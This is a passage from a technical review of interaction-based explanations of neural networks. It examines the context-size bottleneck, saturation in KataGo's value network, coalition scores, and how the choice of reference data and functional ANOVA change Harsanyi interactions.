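A simpler possibility is that the averaging itself produces much of the U. I^(m) is an average over contexts, so effects of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. If the outputs on all masked states of twelve variables were independent random numbers, the typical I^(m) for contexts of size five would be about 1/16 of its value at the smallest or largest size. The U's early appearance in training fits both explanations equally well. Taking the absolute value of the joint effect in each context before averaging would show whether pairs interact weakly in medium contexts or interact strongly with changing signs.

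### Losses that shift the balance

The averaging does not force a dip, however, because Deng and colleagues could train networks without one. They take two random sets of unmasked variables, one inside the other, which contain fractions r1 and r2 of all the variables. They then compute

Δu = v(larger set) − (r2/r1) · v(smaller set)

On average, this subtraction removes the effects of single variables and leaves a weighted sum of pairwise interactions. The weight is greatest for contexts of about r1·n variables and zero beyond about r2·n. One extra loss strengthens these interactions by training the network to classify correctly from Δu alone. The other weakens them by making predictions from Δu as uncertain as possible. Training with either loss takes about two to three times as long as usual.

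The curves took the intended shapes, including a peak in the middle. The next table compares the resulting networks. The first column gives AlexNet's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, and the second gives a five-layer network's accuracy on census data after an adversarial attack.

| Context size favoured in training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on attacked census data |
|---|---|---|
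| None (normal training) | 88.5% | 38.2% |
| Small | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| Medium | 86.7% | 15.9% |
| Large | 88.7% | 7.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so the bottleneck is a tendency of normal training rather than a limit on what a network can usefully learn. Robustness changed a great deal, but context size may not be the only cause. The extra losses had a weight of 10 in the small-context network and 1 in the large-context one, and they also expose a network to masked inputs, which may itself affect robustness.

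In another test, Deng and colleagues masked either random patches of an image or only its border, which left the central object whole. Large-context networks did much better with the border masked, which suggests they relied on the overall layout of the object. Small-context networks did about equally well in both cases, or better with random patches masked.

Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order AND interactions, which suggests that overfitting is another cause of these interactions.

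### Context size is not order

The bottleneck is compatible with the finding that the strongest interactions involve few variables, because the two results concern different quantities. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found stronger AND interactions at low orders than at high ones when they measured the effects of separate sets. The bottleneck concerns I^(m), which mixes a pair's own dividend with a share of the dividend of each larger set that contains the pair. For a triple, that share is m/(n − 2), the chance that the third variable is in the context.

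A U-shaped curve can therefore arise without interactions above order three. Suppose that a pair among twelve variables has a dividend of 1, each of the ten triples containing it has a dividend of −0.2, and every larger set has a dividend of 0. With m of the other variables present, the joint effect of the pair is 1 − 0.2m, which is 1 with no context, 0 with five variables and −1 with all ten. Its absolute value falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, which produces a bottleneck.

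Zhou and colleagues measured dividends and counted more salient AND interactions at middle orders than at low or high ones. They note that this does not conflict with the bottleneck, which concerns a different type of interaction. The middle peak may arise partly because there are more sets of medium size. Ten variables, for example, form 252 sets of five but only 45 pairs. Zhou and colleagues also used AND terms alone, which would have spread any redundancy in the network over many orders. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues allowed OR terms and corrected the outputs for small errors.

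### Finding the cause

Four checks help to separate the causes. They work best in this order, because a flaw in the measurement can reappear in every network.

1. Change the output scale. Extract the interactions once from log odds and once from probabilities. Interactions that appear on only one scale come from the conversion. Parity and a plain OR pass this check, because they have only two output values, and a new scale just multiplies all their interactions by the same number.

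2. Allow OR terms. If hundreds of AND effects with alternating signs collapse into a few OR effects, the network is treating those variables as interchangeable. Parity and votes keep their large high-order effects. The reader should still look at what the remaining rule does, since a vote is simpler than its list of interactions suggests.

3. Repeat with noise. Start by recomputing the masked outputs with fresh random baseline values or a different numerical precision, to estimate s. If the errors are roughly independent, an effect of order k that is no larger than about 2^(k/2) · s could easily be an error. Then add slight noise to the input. An effect that keeps its sign and size is unlikely to be an accident of the exact input values, while an unstable one may be either an error or a real but fragile pattern.

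4. Compare networks. Train the network again from new random weights, and train a different architecture on the same data. Keep the input, the baseline values and the output scale fixed. An interaction that every accurate network contains probably comes from the task or the training data, and one that appears in a single network probably comes from that network's training. Low-order interactions can overlap by chance more often or less often than high-order ones, depending on how many sets there are, so Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing order m with order n − m. With ten variables, for instance, there are 45 sets of two and 45 sets of eight.

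## How can a skewed training set produce high-order interactions?

Masking often creates inputs unlike any in the training data, and a network's output on such inputs depends on how it extrapolates. In Go, this alone may produce many high-order interactions in an explanation. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) attribute the high-order interactions they found in KataGo to its training boards, which nearly always hold similar numbers of black and white stones. Their account is plausible, but their proof contains an error, and they did not test the account by changing the training data.

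### Unbalanced boards

KataGo searches through possible moves with the help of two networks. The policy network suggests moves, and the value network estimates each side's chance of winning from the position alone. Zhou and colleagues explained only the value network. They let KataGo play both sides on a full-size board and chose five white and five black stones from each position as the input variables. The output v is the log odds that white wins, so positive effects favour white.

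Players take turns, so the numbers of black and white stones stay similar during a game, but masking can remove all five black stones and leave all five white ones. In 672 of the 1,024 masked boards, the numbers of unmasked black and white stones differ by at most one. They differ by two in 240 boards and by more than two in the other 112.

The researchers averaged v over all masked boards with the same k. The curve through the eleven averages flattens at both ends, whereas it would be straight if every extra stone were worth the same amount. A further white stone therefore adds little when white already has several more than black. The researchers call this saturation and consider it the main cause of the high-order interactions.

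The uncorrected effects were also very large. The strongest 1%, computed before any division into AND and OR parts, had an average size of about 38, judging from a tolerance of 0.38 that the researchers set at 1% of that average. Since log odds of 7 already mean a 99.9% chance of winning, effects this large are compatible with realistic outputs only if they almost completely cancel.

### From a flat curve to large interactions

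In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues try to prove that saturation causes high-order interactions. They approximate the average score by a quadratic function of the number of stones present. The Harsanyi dividend of a set of m stones is then an alternating sum of the average scores for each subset size, each multiplied by the number of subsets of that size. Zhou and colleagues state that the quadratic terms "cannot cancel out with each other" and conclude that interactions grow with order.

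The terms cancel for every set of three or more stones. For three stones, the formula multiplies the scores with 3, 2, 1 and 0 stones present by 1, −3, 3 and −1. The squares of the stone counts are 9, 4, 1 and 0, so the sum is 9 − 12 + 3 − 0 = 0. For four stones, it is 16 − 36 + 24 − 4 + 0 = 0. In general, for m stones, the formula takes the m-th difference of the curve, which is the result of subtracting neighbouring values m times in a row. The third and later differences of any quadratic are zero, so the curve in the appendix produces effects for single stones and pairs but no high-order interactions.

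The argument works if the score levels off more sharply. Suppose all the stones are white, so k is the number present, and let the score be v = min(k, 2). The first two stones then each add 1 and further stones add nothing. The interaction of three stones is 2 − 3·2 + 3·1 − 0 = −1, and that of m stones is (−1)^m · (m − 2). The table compares this score with two that level off more gradually.

| Stones in the set | Quadratic: v = k − k²/20 | Gradual: v = 2 − 2/2^k | Clipped: v = min(k, 2) |
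|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.125 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.031 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.002 | 8 |

All three curves flatten over ten stones, but interactions grow with order only in the clipped one. This growth therefore depends more on how abruptly the score stops rising than on whether it stops.

Using OR terms shortens the description of the clipped score but doesn't lower its order. With ten stones, eleven OR interactions reproduce every output. Ten of them have order nine and size 1, and the other has order ten and size −8. By the same argument as for parity, any mixture of AND and OR terms needs tenth-order effects with a combined size of at least 8.

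With both colours on the board, some sets are affected more than others. If the score depends only on k, a set S of w white and b black stones has the Harsanyi dividend

I(S) = (−1)^b · Δ^(w+b) f(−b)

where f(k) is the score at imbalance k and Δ^(w+b) f(−b) is the (w + b)-th difference of its values from k = −b to k = w. Suppose that f(k) equals k but stops at 2 and −2. A set of five white stones and three black ones then has an interaction of 14, although the score never leaves the range from −2 to 2. A set of four white and four black stones has an interaction of 0, because the bends at the two ends of the curve cancel.

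If a roughly symmetrical saturation curve is responsible, the uncorrected interactions should be much stronger in sets with unequal numbers of the two colours than in sets of the same size with equal numbers. Zhou and colleagues report strength only by order, so this prediction can't be checked against their reported results. Strong high-order interactions alone cannot identify the cause, because independent variation in the outputs also produces them.

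The average curve is not conclusive either, because interactions come from individual boards, and scores that stop abruptly at different points on different boards average to a gentle curve. Measuring how much the imbalance contributes would require fitting each board's curve separately and calculating its differences.

### Is the training data to blame?

Even if saturation explains the interactions, something other than the shortage of unbalanced boards may cause it. KataGo learns to predict wins and losses, and the usual training loss for this task pushes the log odds with a strength equal to the prediction error. When white wins a position where the network gave it a 50% chance, the error is 0.5. If the network gave it a 99.9% chance, the error is 0.001, so training does little to raise the estimate further. The log odds could therefore flatten in decided positions even if the training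 data contained plenty of them.

KataGo's original training run also sampled decided positions less often. Once the losing side's chance of winning had stayed below 5% for several turns, the program kept each position as training data with a reduced probability, as low as about 10%. This skew against decided positions overlaps with a skew in stone counts, since a large surplus of stones usually decides the game, but correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

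The training games did include some unbalanced boards. About 5% of the games in that run gave black free moves, up to three on a full-size board. Most of these games also gave white extra points to compensate, so the extra black stones did not make black the favourite. If a shortage of examples causes the flattening, one might expect it to set in earlier for surpluses of white stones than of black ones.

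A later version of KataGo offers a better comparison. The forum post *KataGo new run*, by KataGo's developer lightvector, describes training that included a small number of games in which the side that searched more deeply started at a disadvantage, for example by giving handicap stones. Extracting interactions on the same boards from networks trained before and after this change would show whether unbalanced games straighten the curve and weaken the high-order interactions. The two networks would differ in other ways too, so retraining one network with and without handicap games would be a cleaner test.

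### Subtracting the average score

Zhou and colleagues change the explanation and leave the network as it is. They replace the score v of each masked board with

u(x_T) = v(x_T) − a_k

where a_k is an offset for boards with imbalance k. The eleven offsets start at the average scores. The extraction then adjusts them, together with the division into AND and OR parts, to minimise the total size of all effects. It also allows a correction of up to 0.38 to each output, which is enough to move a 50% chance of winning to 59%.

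An optional penalty discourages interactions among six to ten stones. It adds five times their total size to the quantity being minimised, so each of them counts six times as much as a smaller interaction. (As printed, the formula applies the factor of five only to AND interactions, probably because of missing brackets.)

The correction made high-order AND and OR interactions much weaker in the games that Zhou and colleagues plotted. Explanations also became sparser, with 80–85% of effects negligible before the correction and more than 90% small after it, in a test on 50 boards. With 2,046 possible effects, that is a drop from roughly 300–400 sizeable effects to about 200 or fewer. The comparison is loose because Zhou and colleagues do not state whether both figures come from the same boards and the same threshold. They also do not report separate results for the offsets and the penalty,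 so the reduction cannot be attributed to removing saturation alone.

The corrected interactions describe u, the shifted score. Suppose that every white stone adds 1 to v and every black stone subtracts 1. The average score at imbalance k is then k, so subtracting it leaves u at zero on every board. The explanation would show no effects, even though every stone changes v. In less extreme cases, a white stone that helps white, but less than a typical white stone does, can have a negative score after the correction. Adding a_k back to u recovers the network's actual output on a masked board.

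With five stones of each colour, the full and the fully masked boards both have k = 0, so the correction subtracts a_0 from both and the difference between them stays the same. The correction does change how much of this difference each effect accounts for.

The offsets can also remove interactions that have nothing to do with saturation. In the formula for all ten stones, masked boards with the same k have the same sign, because their stone counts are all even or all odd. Setting each a_k to the board's own average for that k therefore makes the ten-stone AND interaction exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. The extraction will not always produce those values, since they may increase the total size of other effects. But a drop in the strength of the highest orders does not by itself show that the correction has removed an artefact.

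The penalty reduces high-order interactions by design. When several ways of dividing the output among interactions fit equally well, it selects one with smaller interactions, which may be easier to read but is not better evidence about the network. A useful control would be to apply the same correction to a network that has known high-order interactions but no saturation, and check that those interactions remain.

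Theory does not settle how sparse Go explanations should be. The argument by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the average output rises as more variables are unmasked. In Go, unmasking adds stones for both sides, so the average need not rise for either player. Zhou and colleagues say they could not verify the conditions of an earlier version of the theory, so they relied on counting effects.

### Making the remaining interactions readable

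Even after the correction, a single board usually had about 100 to 250 salient interactions, with a threshold of 15% of the largest effect. That is too many for a player to study. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for coalitions, groups of stones that appear together in many interactions. For example, the interactions {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8} all contain the coalition {1, 3, 8}. The score of a coalition T is

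φ(T) = Σ_{S ⊇ T} (|T| / |S|) · [I_and(S) + I_or(S)]

In the example, {1, 3, 8} receives the full effect of its own interaction, three quarters of the four-stone interaction's effect and three fifths of the five-stone interaction's effect. A positive total favours white.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) sets out the theory behind this score, φ. For a single variable, φ is the Shapley value. For a larger coalition, it usually differs from the sum of the members' Shapley values, because it leaves out interactions that contain only some of the members. Suppose the interaction {1, 2} has an effect of 1, {1, 2, 3, 4} has an effect of 4 and {2, 3, 4} has an effect of −3. The coalition {1, 2} scores 1 + 4/2 = 3. The Shapley values of its members add up to 2, because variable 2 also receives a third of −3.

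Professional players helped Zhou and colleagues mark 50 coalitions and discussed some of their scores. In one game, adding white stone 1 to the coalition {2, 3, 8} or {2, 3, 7} lowered the score, and the players agreed that this stone achieved little. In another game, {1, 5, 8} scored higher than {1, 2, 8}, which matched their view that stone 5 protected the other white stones while stone 2 had much less value. In a third, they agreed that stones 1, 3 and 8 already formed a shape that made stone 2 a wasted move.

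The players could not explain why, in the third game, {6, 7, 8} favoured white with a score of 1.00 while {3, 6, 7} favoured black with −1.15. They were also puzzled by a fourth game, in which {1, 2, 3, 4} scored 1.34 and {1, 2, 3, 9} scored −1.71. In a further example, adding a black stone moved the score towards white. Zhou and colleagues took this to mean that the network gave the stone a low value, but the players thought it was a valuable move.

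The formula does not support all of these readings. Suppose stones 2 and 3 jointly add 1 to white's score and stone 1 adds another 1 on its own. The coalition {2, 3} scores 1, but {1, 2, 3} scores 0, because no interaction contains all three stones. The score falls when stone 1 joins, even though stone 1 helps white, so a falling score is not evidence of a wasted move. Neither is a rising score when a black stone joins. If the scores come from the corrected interactions, as the order of the paper suggests, subtracting the typical value of a stone makes such readings even less reliable. Removing a stone and comparing the network's outputs is a simpler way to find out what the stone is worth.

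The players' judgements are also weak evidence that the coalitions are real, because the players co-authored the paper. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 coalitions matched the players' views, or how often the players would have found an explanation for a random group of stones.

Zheng and colleagues later proposed measures of whether a coalition acts as a unit. To calculate one of them, Q, they add up the strengths of all interactions that involve the coalition's members, weighting each interaction by the members' share of it. Q is the fraction of this total that comes from interactions containing the whole coalition. They tested Q on networks trained to fit 20 functions with known interactions. It averaged 0.948 for groups that the function always used together, 0.590 for groups that it sometimes split, and 0.013 for groups that it never used as a whole.

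In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large, well above the 0.445 that any pair would have if all sets of ten words had effects of equal size. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title *Blair Witch* in half, had a Q of 0.425, close to that level.

For Go, the later paper reports coalition scores and players' opinions but no values of Q. The positions came from 40-move openings, and professional players chose the ten stones. Some coalitions came from the players and others from the network's strongest interactions. Five hired experts compared the results with their own understanding of the game, and some coalitions did not fit it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned long-term regularities that people miss. The experts said they had learned something new, but the paper does not test whether they played better afterwards.

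The experts also advised leaving out coalitions of more than six stones, because these often had negligible effects and probably reflected noise. The study therefore provides little evidence about large patterns in Go. The later paper prints the correction for imbalance as v + a_k, which is probably a misprint, because taken literally it would double the average saturation curve.

### Evidence from outside Go

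Class imbalance should not change a perfect classifier's interactions when they are measured on log odds. If one class makes up 90% of the training data instead of half, and the examples within each class stay the same, the correct log odds of that class rise by log 9, or about 2.2, for every input. Adding the same constant to every output does not change any interaction. Any effect of class imbalance on these interactions must therefore come from imperfect learning, for example because the network has too few examples of the rare class.

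Gaps in the inputs can even lower the order of what a network learns. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on data from which they had removed certain combinations of inputs. In one example, three voters each vote +1 or −1 and the network has to predict the majority, but voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The true majority is

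(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3) / 2

and the network tends towards a function without the three-way product:

(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3) / 2

The true majority and the simpler learned function agree on all the training data. If all three voters vote +1 and the baseline is −1, the three-way Harsanyi dividend is −4 for the true majority and 0 for the learned function. The learned function gives +1 instead of −1 when voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, which is one of the combinations missing from the training data.

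Abbe and colleagues proved that three simplified types of network prefer the simplest function that fits the data, and they observed the same preference in transformers, the type of network behind language models. The preference was weaker with very large learning rates and in some other architectures. Their theory covers functions of a few variables, so it may not apply to a large Go network. Still, their results contradict any general rule that missing data produces high-order interactions.

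Misleading correlations can also favour simple patterns. *Complexity Matters* (2024) introduces an artificial dataset in which a complex feature always determines the label and a simpler one only correlates with it. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two training algorithms on data of this kind. A three-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple feature. When trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the network learned more of the complex feature and was more accurate on test data. Neither experiment covers the reverse case, in which the complex feature is the misleading one and might add high-order interactions that the task does not need.

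A different kind of skew makes complex functions easier to learn. Suppose that the label is the product of three inputs, each +1 or −1. If both values are equally common, no single input gives any information about the label. If each input is +1 in 75% of cases, the label is +1 in 62.5% of cases when the first input is +1, and in 37.5% when it is −1. The network can then identify the relevant inputs one at a time. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that, with random biases of this kind, a network trained layer by layer can learn any function of a few inputs, and that the number of examples it needs grows roughly with the square of the total number of inputs. Skewed data could therefore lead to more high-order interactions because the network has learned the task better.

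None of these studies extracts AND and OR interactions, and no published experiment appears to vary class balance, the number of rare classes or a misleading correlation and measure the effect on interactions of each order. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of networks that rely on misleading cues, lists more complex cues and fields other than vision among the topics that need more research. The evidence that skewed data causes high-order interactions is therefore limited to KataGo, and it is indirect.

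A direct test would be to train several copies of one network on balanced data and several on skewed data, with the same number of examples and different random starting weights. Interactions should be extracted from every copy in the same way, with no offsets or penalties on high orders. In Go, some of the flattening may be correct, because a fifth extra stone adds little to a game that is already won, so the researchers could also have strong players or a deep search evaluate the unbalanced boards.

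## Does the choice of reference data change the interactions of a fixed model?

Skewed data can change the interactions in an explanation even when the network stays the same, because many methods use data to decide what replaces a masked feature. The Harsanyi formula compares the network's outputs under different masks, so different replacements give different interactions. The same rule about ten features can look almost entirely high-order with one reference dataset and have almost no high-order effects with another.

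### Four meanings of "absent"

Let f be the model, x the input, S the set of features that stay unmasked and E an average. Researchers use four main definitions of the output v(x_S).

| Choice | Values of the absent features | v(x_S) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed value b for each feature | f(x_S, b) |
| Marginal | Values from random rows of the data, whatever the kept features are | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
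| Conditional | Values from rows that match the kept features | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |
| Causal | Values that would follow if someone set the kept features to x_S | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] |

Many papers call the marginal choice "interventional", so it is easily confused with the causal choice. Setting a person's income in the model's input changes nothing else in that input, but in a causal model a higher income might also change where the person lives. Witter and colleagues define the causal choice with a structural causal model, which has a diagram showing how variables affect each other and an equation for each variable. Their method explains an outcome in the causal model, so applying it to a fixed network means treating the network's output as that outcome.

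A marginal interaction is the mean of the baseline interactions (Harsanyi dividends) computed with each row of the data as the baseline in turn. This holds because the formula for a dividend only adds and subtracts outputs. When the features are independent, the conditional choice gives the same result as the marginal one.

Checking that an explanation reconstructs the output exactly cannot tell us which choice of reference data is right. Bordt and von Luxburg consider every definition of v that returns the model's output when all features are kept and otherwise depends only on the values of the kept features. They prove that these definitions correspond one-to-one with the ways of writing the function as a sum of single-feature effects and interactions.

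### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Statisticians have long used a decomposition of this kind called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). It splits a function into its mean, an effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each larger set. The effect of a set S is

f_S(x) = v(x_S) − Σ_{T ⊂ S} f_T(x)

where the sum runs over all smaller sets inside S, including the empty one. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that at any given input this effect equals the Harsanyi dividend of S under the same definition of v. With independent features and the marginal choice, every effect averages zero and the effects are uncorrelated. The variance of the output is then the sum of their variances, so each effect has a definite share.

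Take f = x1 AND x2, where the features are independent and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The decomposition is

- mean: p²
- effect of x1: p(x1 − p)
- effect of x2: p(x2 − p)
- interaction: (x1 − p)(x2 − p)

Each feature has variance p(1 − p). The two single-feature effects therefore have variance p³(1 − p) each, and the interaction has variance p²(1 − p)². The interaction's share of the total is

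(1 − p) / (1 + p)

The table gives this share for three values of p. Its last column applies the same calculation to an AND of ten features.

| p | Interaction's share of the variance | Interaction at the input (1, 1) | Ten-feature AND: share from sets of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.81 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.02% |

The output is 0 only if at least one feature is 0. When both features are usually 1, they are rarely 0 together, so adding a separate loss for each feature is nearly correct. When both are usually 0, knowing only one feature helps little in predicting the output.

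The third column also follows from averaging over baselines. At the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives an interaction of 1. Every other baseline gives 0, because at least one feature already equals its baseline value. The marginal interaction is therefore the probability of the baseline (0, 0), which is (1 − p)².

The AND of ten features equals 1 only for the all-ones input. If each reference feature is independently 1 with probability p, the share of order k in the explanation of that input is the probability that exactly k reference features are 0, given that at least one is. The average order falls from 9 at p = 0.1 to about 1.5 at p = 0.9. With a fixed baseline of 0, the explanation is a single tenth-order interaction of size 1 whatever p is. The number of high-order interactions therefore depends on both the function and the reference.

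For x1 OR x2, the interaction's share instead rises with p. It is p / (2 − p), which is 5% at p = 0.1 and 82% at p = 0.9. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses the case p = 0.5, where AND and OR have the same single-feature effects and interactions of the same size, 0.25, with opposite signs. A functional ANOVA therefore does not represent OR interactions as a separate type.

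Lengerich and colleagues use this to reinterpret simulated genetic data from Wright, Ziegler and König, who had tested whether random forests learn interactions. One simulation, labelled "interaction only", used x1·x2, and another, labelled "synergistic", used x1 + x2 + x1·x2. When each feature is equally often 0 or 1, both simulations have the same interaction, but the single-feature effects are three times as strong in the second. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests found interactions more easily when the features also had strong effects of their own.

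### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the four choices can give different interactions even for very simple functions. The next table gives the interaction at the input (1, 1) between two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first three rows follow from formulas by Fumagalli and colleagues. The last row assumes that x1 affects x2, so that raising x1 by 1 raises x2 by 0.9 on average.

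| Choice | Interaction in x1 + x2 | Interaction in x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1.9 |
| Conditional | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Causal, x1 affects x2 | −0.9 | 1 |

The conditional choice gives a strong interaction even for a plain sum. If x1 is 1, x2 is 0.9 on average, so the expected output is 1.9 when only x1 is known. The same holds when only x2 is known. The output is 2 when both are known and 0 on average when neither is, so the interaction is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8. This negative effect corrects for counting the shared information twice. It comes from the correlation between the inputs in the data, since the function has no interaction term.

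The marginal choice gives an interaction of 0 for the sum, but its interaction for the product still depends on the correlation. When both features are absent, their values come from the same row, and the product averages 0.9. When one feature is kept at 1, the product no longer reflects the correlation and averages 0. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0.9 = 1.9.

The causal result depends on the diagram. If a third variable caused the correlation and neither feature affected the other, the causal row would match the marginal one. We can't distinguish these cases from the correlation alone, and when common causes are unobserved, even a correct diagram may not be enough to calculate the effects. Witter and colleagues prove that if the data and the diagram determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they also determine the effect of setting any combination, so it is enough to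 check the features one at a time.

Bordt and von Luxburg's result about capped indices reflects the same difference. If a model is a sum of parts with at most n features each, the marginal choice never produces an interaction among more than n features, however strongly the features depend on each other. The conditional choice guarantees this only when the features are independent.

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of the function 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 and a fourth feature that the function ignores. All four features equal 1 in the input. When every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, the conditional choice gives the ignored feature about as large an individual effect as the others. For the exact function, the individual effects are 6.4 for the ignored feature and 6.5 for each of the others. They add up to 25.9, but the output is only 7.1 above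 its average, so the interactions must sum to −18.8. With a baseline of 0, the interactions sum to +2.

Shares of variance also become unreliable. For the sum x1 + x2 in the table, each marginal effect has a variance of 1, but the output has a variance of 3.8. The remaining 1.8 comes from the correlation between the two effects and cannot be assigned to either feature alone.

In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA for dependent features. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated, under the features' actual joint distribution, with every function of a smaller subset of its features. Under this definition, a plain sum has no interaction, however correlated the features are. The product x1·x2 has an interaction of 0.1 at the input (1, 1).

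Lengerich and colleagues compute this decomposition for tree-based models, where each pairwise effect is a table of numbers. Their algorithm subtracts each row's weighted average from the entries in that row and adds it to the corresponding single-feature effect. It then does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. The model's predictions stay the same.

In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude originally made the most expensive property appear to be in the Pacific Ocean. This effect disappeared after the procedure moved the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the interaction.

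The weights given to combinations of feature values still matter. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two on a model that imitates COMPAS, a risk score used in bail decisions in the United States. The strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the weights. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the choice of weights changed part of the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was involved in many interactions. The curve for age hardly changed in the models that fit single-feature effects first.

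Sometimes no single distribution is correct. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that the decomposition is unique only once the analyst has chosen a distribution, and that analysts in environmental and climate science may be unable to choose just one.

### Inputs that the model has never seen

The baseline and marginal choices can combine feature values that never occur together. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A model has to extrapolate to such inputs, and its training data doesn't constrain its output there. Masked Go boards with five white stones and no black ones raise the same problem.

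An extreme case shows how this affects interactions. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, and each equals 1 in half of the examples. The four functions in the table then make the same predictions on all the data. The columns give the interaction at (1, 1).

| Function the model has learned | Baseline of 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
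| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x1 OR x2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first two choices distinguish the functions, but only by testing them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The conditional choice avoids these inputs, so it can't show whether the model uses one feature, both or a combination. The unfamiliar inputs are needed to learn what the network computes or how it will behave when the two features differ. They aren't needed to learn what the features reveal about predictions on similar data, and explanations that use them don't reliably answer that question.

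Most of the evidence that extrapolation misleads explanations concerns permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) shows that for linear regression the average score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's sum of squared deviations from its mean, a formula that does not include correlation with other features. A linear model extends the same straight line to unfamiliar inputs, but a flexible model may do anything there, which can change its score.

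Using random forests trained on six real datasets, Oh compared sampling replacement values from the whole training set with sampling them from the 20, 50 or 200 rows nearest to the input. Distance was measured on the two features most correlated with the one under study. The ranking of features changed moderately. Its rank correlation with the original (1 means an identical order) was 0.47–0.58 for Californian housing and 0.80–0.82 for medical insurance. The share of the explanation due to interactions changed by at most 0.07.

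Oh's method uses the same replacement row in all four outputs it compares, so a sum of single-feature effects still gets an interaction of exactly zero. The test changes which baselines enter the average but still combines them marginally, so this small change does not show that the conditional choice in the tables above would be harmless.

Detection was less accurate with nearby rows than with rows from the whole training set. Oh fitted models to the function x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, with a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x3. With nearby rows, the true pair, x3 and x4, ranked first in 79% of explanations of the random forest and 84% of explanations of a boosted-tree model.

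### Keeping the masked inputs realistic

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three remedies for tabular data. The first converts each feature to a normal distribution by rank and predicts it from the other features. It then shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion. Many datasets do not meet this condition. For example, two features whose values lie on a ring can be uncorrelated but strongly dependent, which is impossible under a Gaussian copula.

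The second remedy applies the same conversion to knockoffs, artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations. The third divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each data point only to the ends of its own interval. These small moves keep the inputs realistic, but they measure the effect of changing a feature slightly rather than removing it. If the model is smooth, the simpler of the two scores based on this idea also shrinks towards zero as the intervals get narrower.

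In their experiments, the restricted methods identified the important variables much better than unrestricted shuffling did. These methods score single features, so the result does not show that they recover interactions. Drawing realistic replacements separately for every masked state would also bring back the spurious interactions that the conditional choice creates in additive functions.

Another approach is to train the network on randomly masked inputs, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. With the usual classification loss, the best output for a masked input is the probability of each class given the visible features, so the network learns a version of the conditional choice. In the example with identical features, it should predict 1 whenever either feature is visible and equals 1, and so produce the −0.5 interaction whichever function the original model had learned. The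 explanation also describes the newly trained network, which may differ from the one in use. Fumagalli and colleagues mention a related method that trains a separate model for each set of kept features, which makes the explanation also reflect the effects of the training procedure.

Researchers can also learn the baseline values by optimisation, but the objective affects the result. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), the interaction is (1 − b1)(1 − b2), where b1 and b2 are the baseline values. An objective that rewards small interactions can set b1 to 1, which makes the interaction zero but leaves x1 unmasked. Requiring a minimum distance between the baseline and the input prevents this, but researchers still have to choose that distance.

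For a network that is already in use, a simpler check is to keep the interaction from each baseline row instead of only the average. In the AND example with p = 0.5, the average of 0.25 comes from an interaction of 1 in a quarter of the rows and 0 in the rest. An interaction with the same sign and a similar size in nearly every row depends little on the reference data. If the sign changes between rows, the average is not very informative about the network. A useful first step is then to check whether the rows with the largest effects produce realistic masked inputs. With ten features and 100 rows, computing the interactions takes at most 102,400 model runs.

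## Do interactions found in one input reappear in others?

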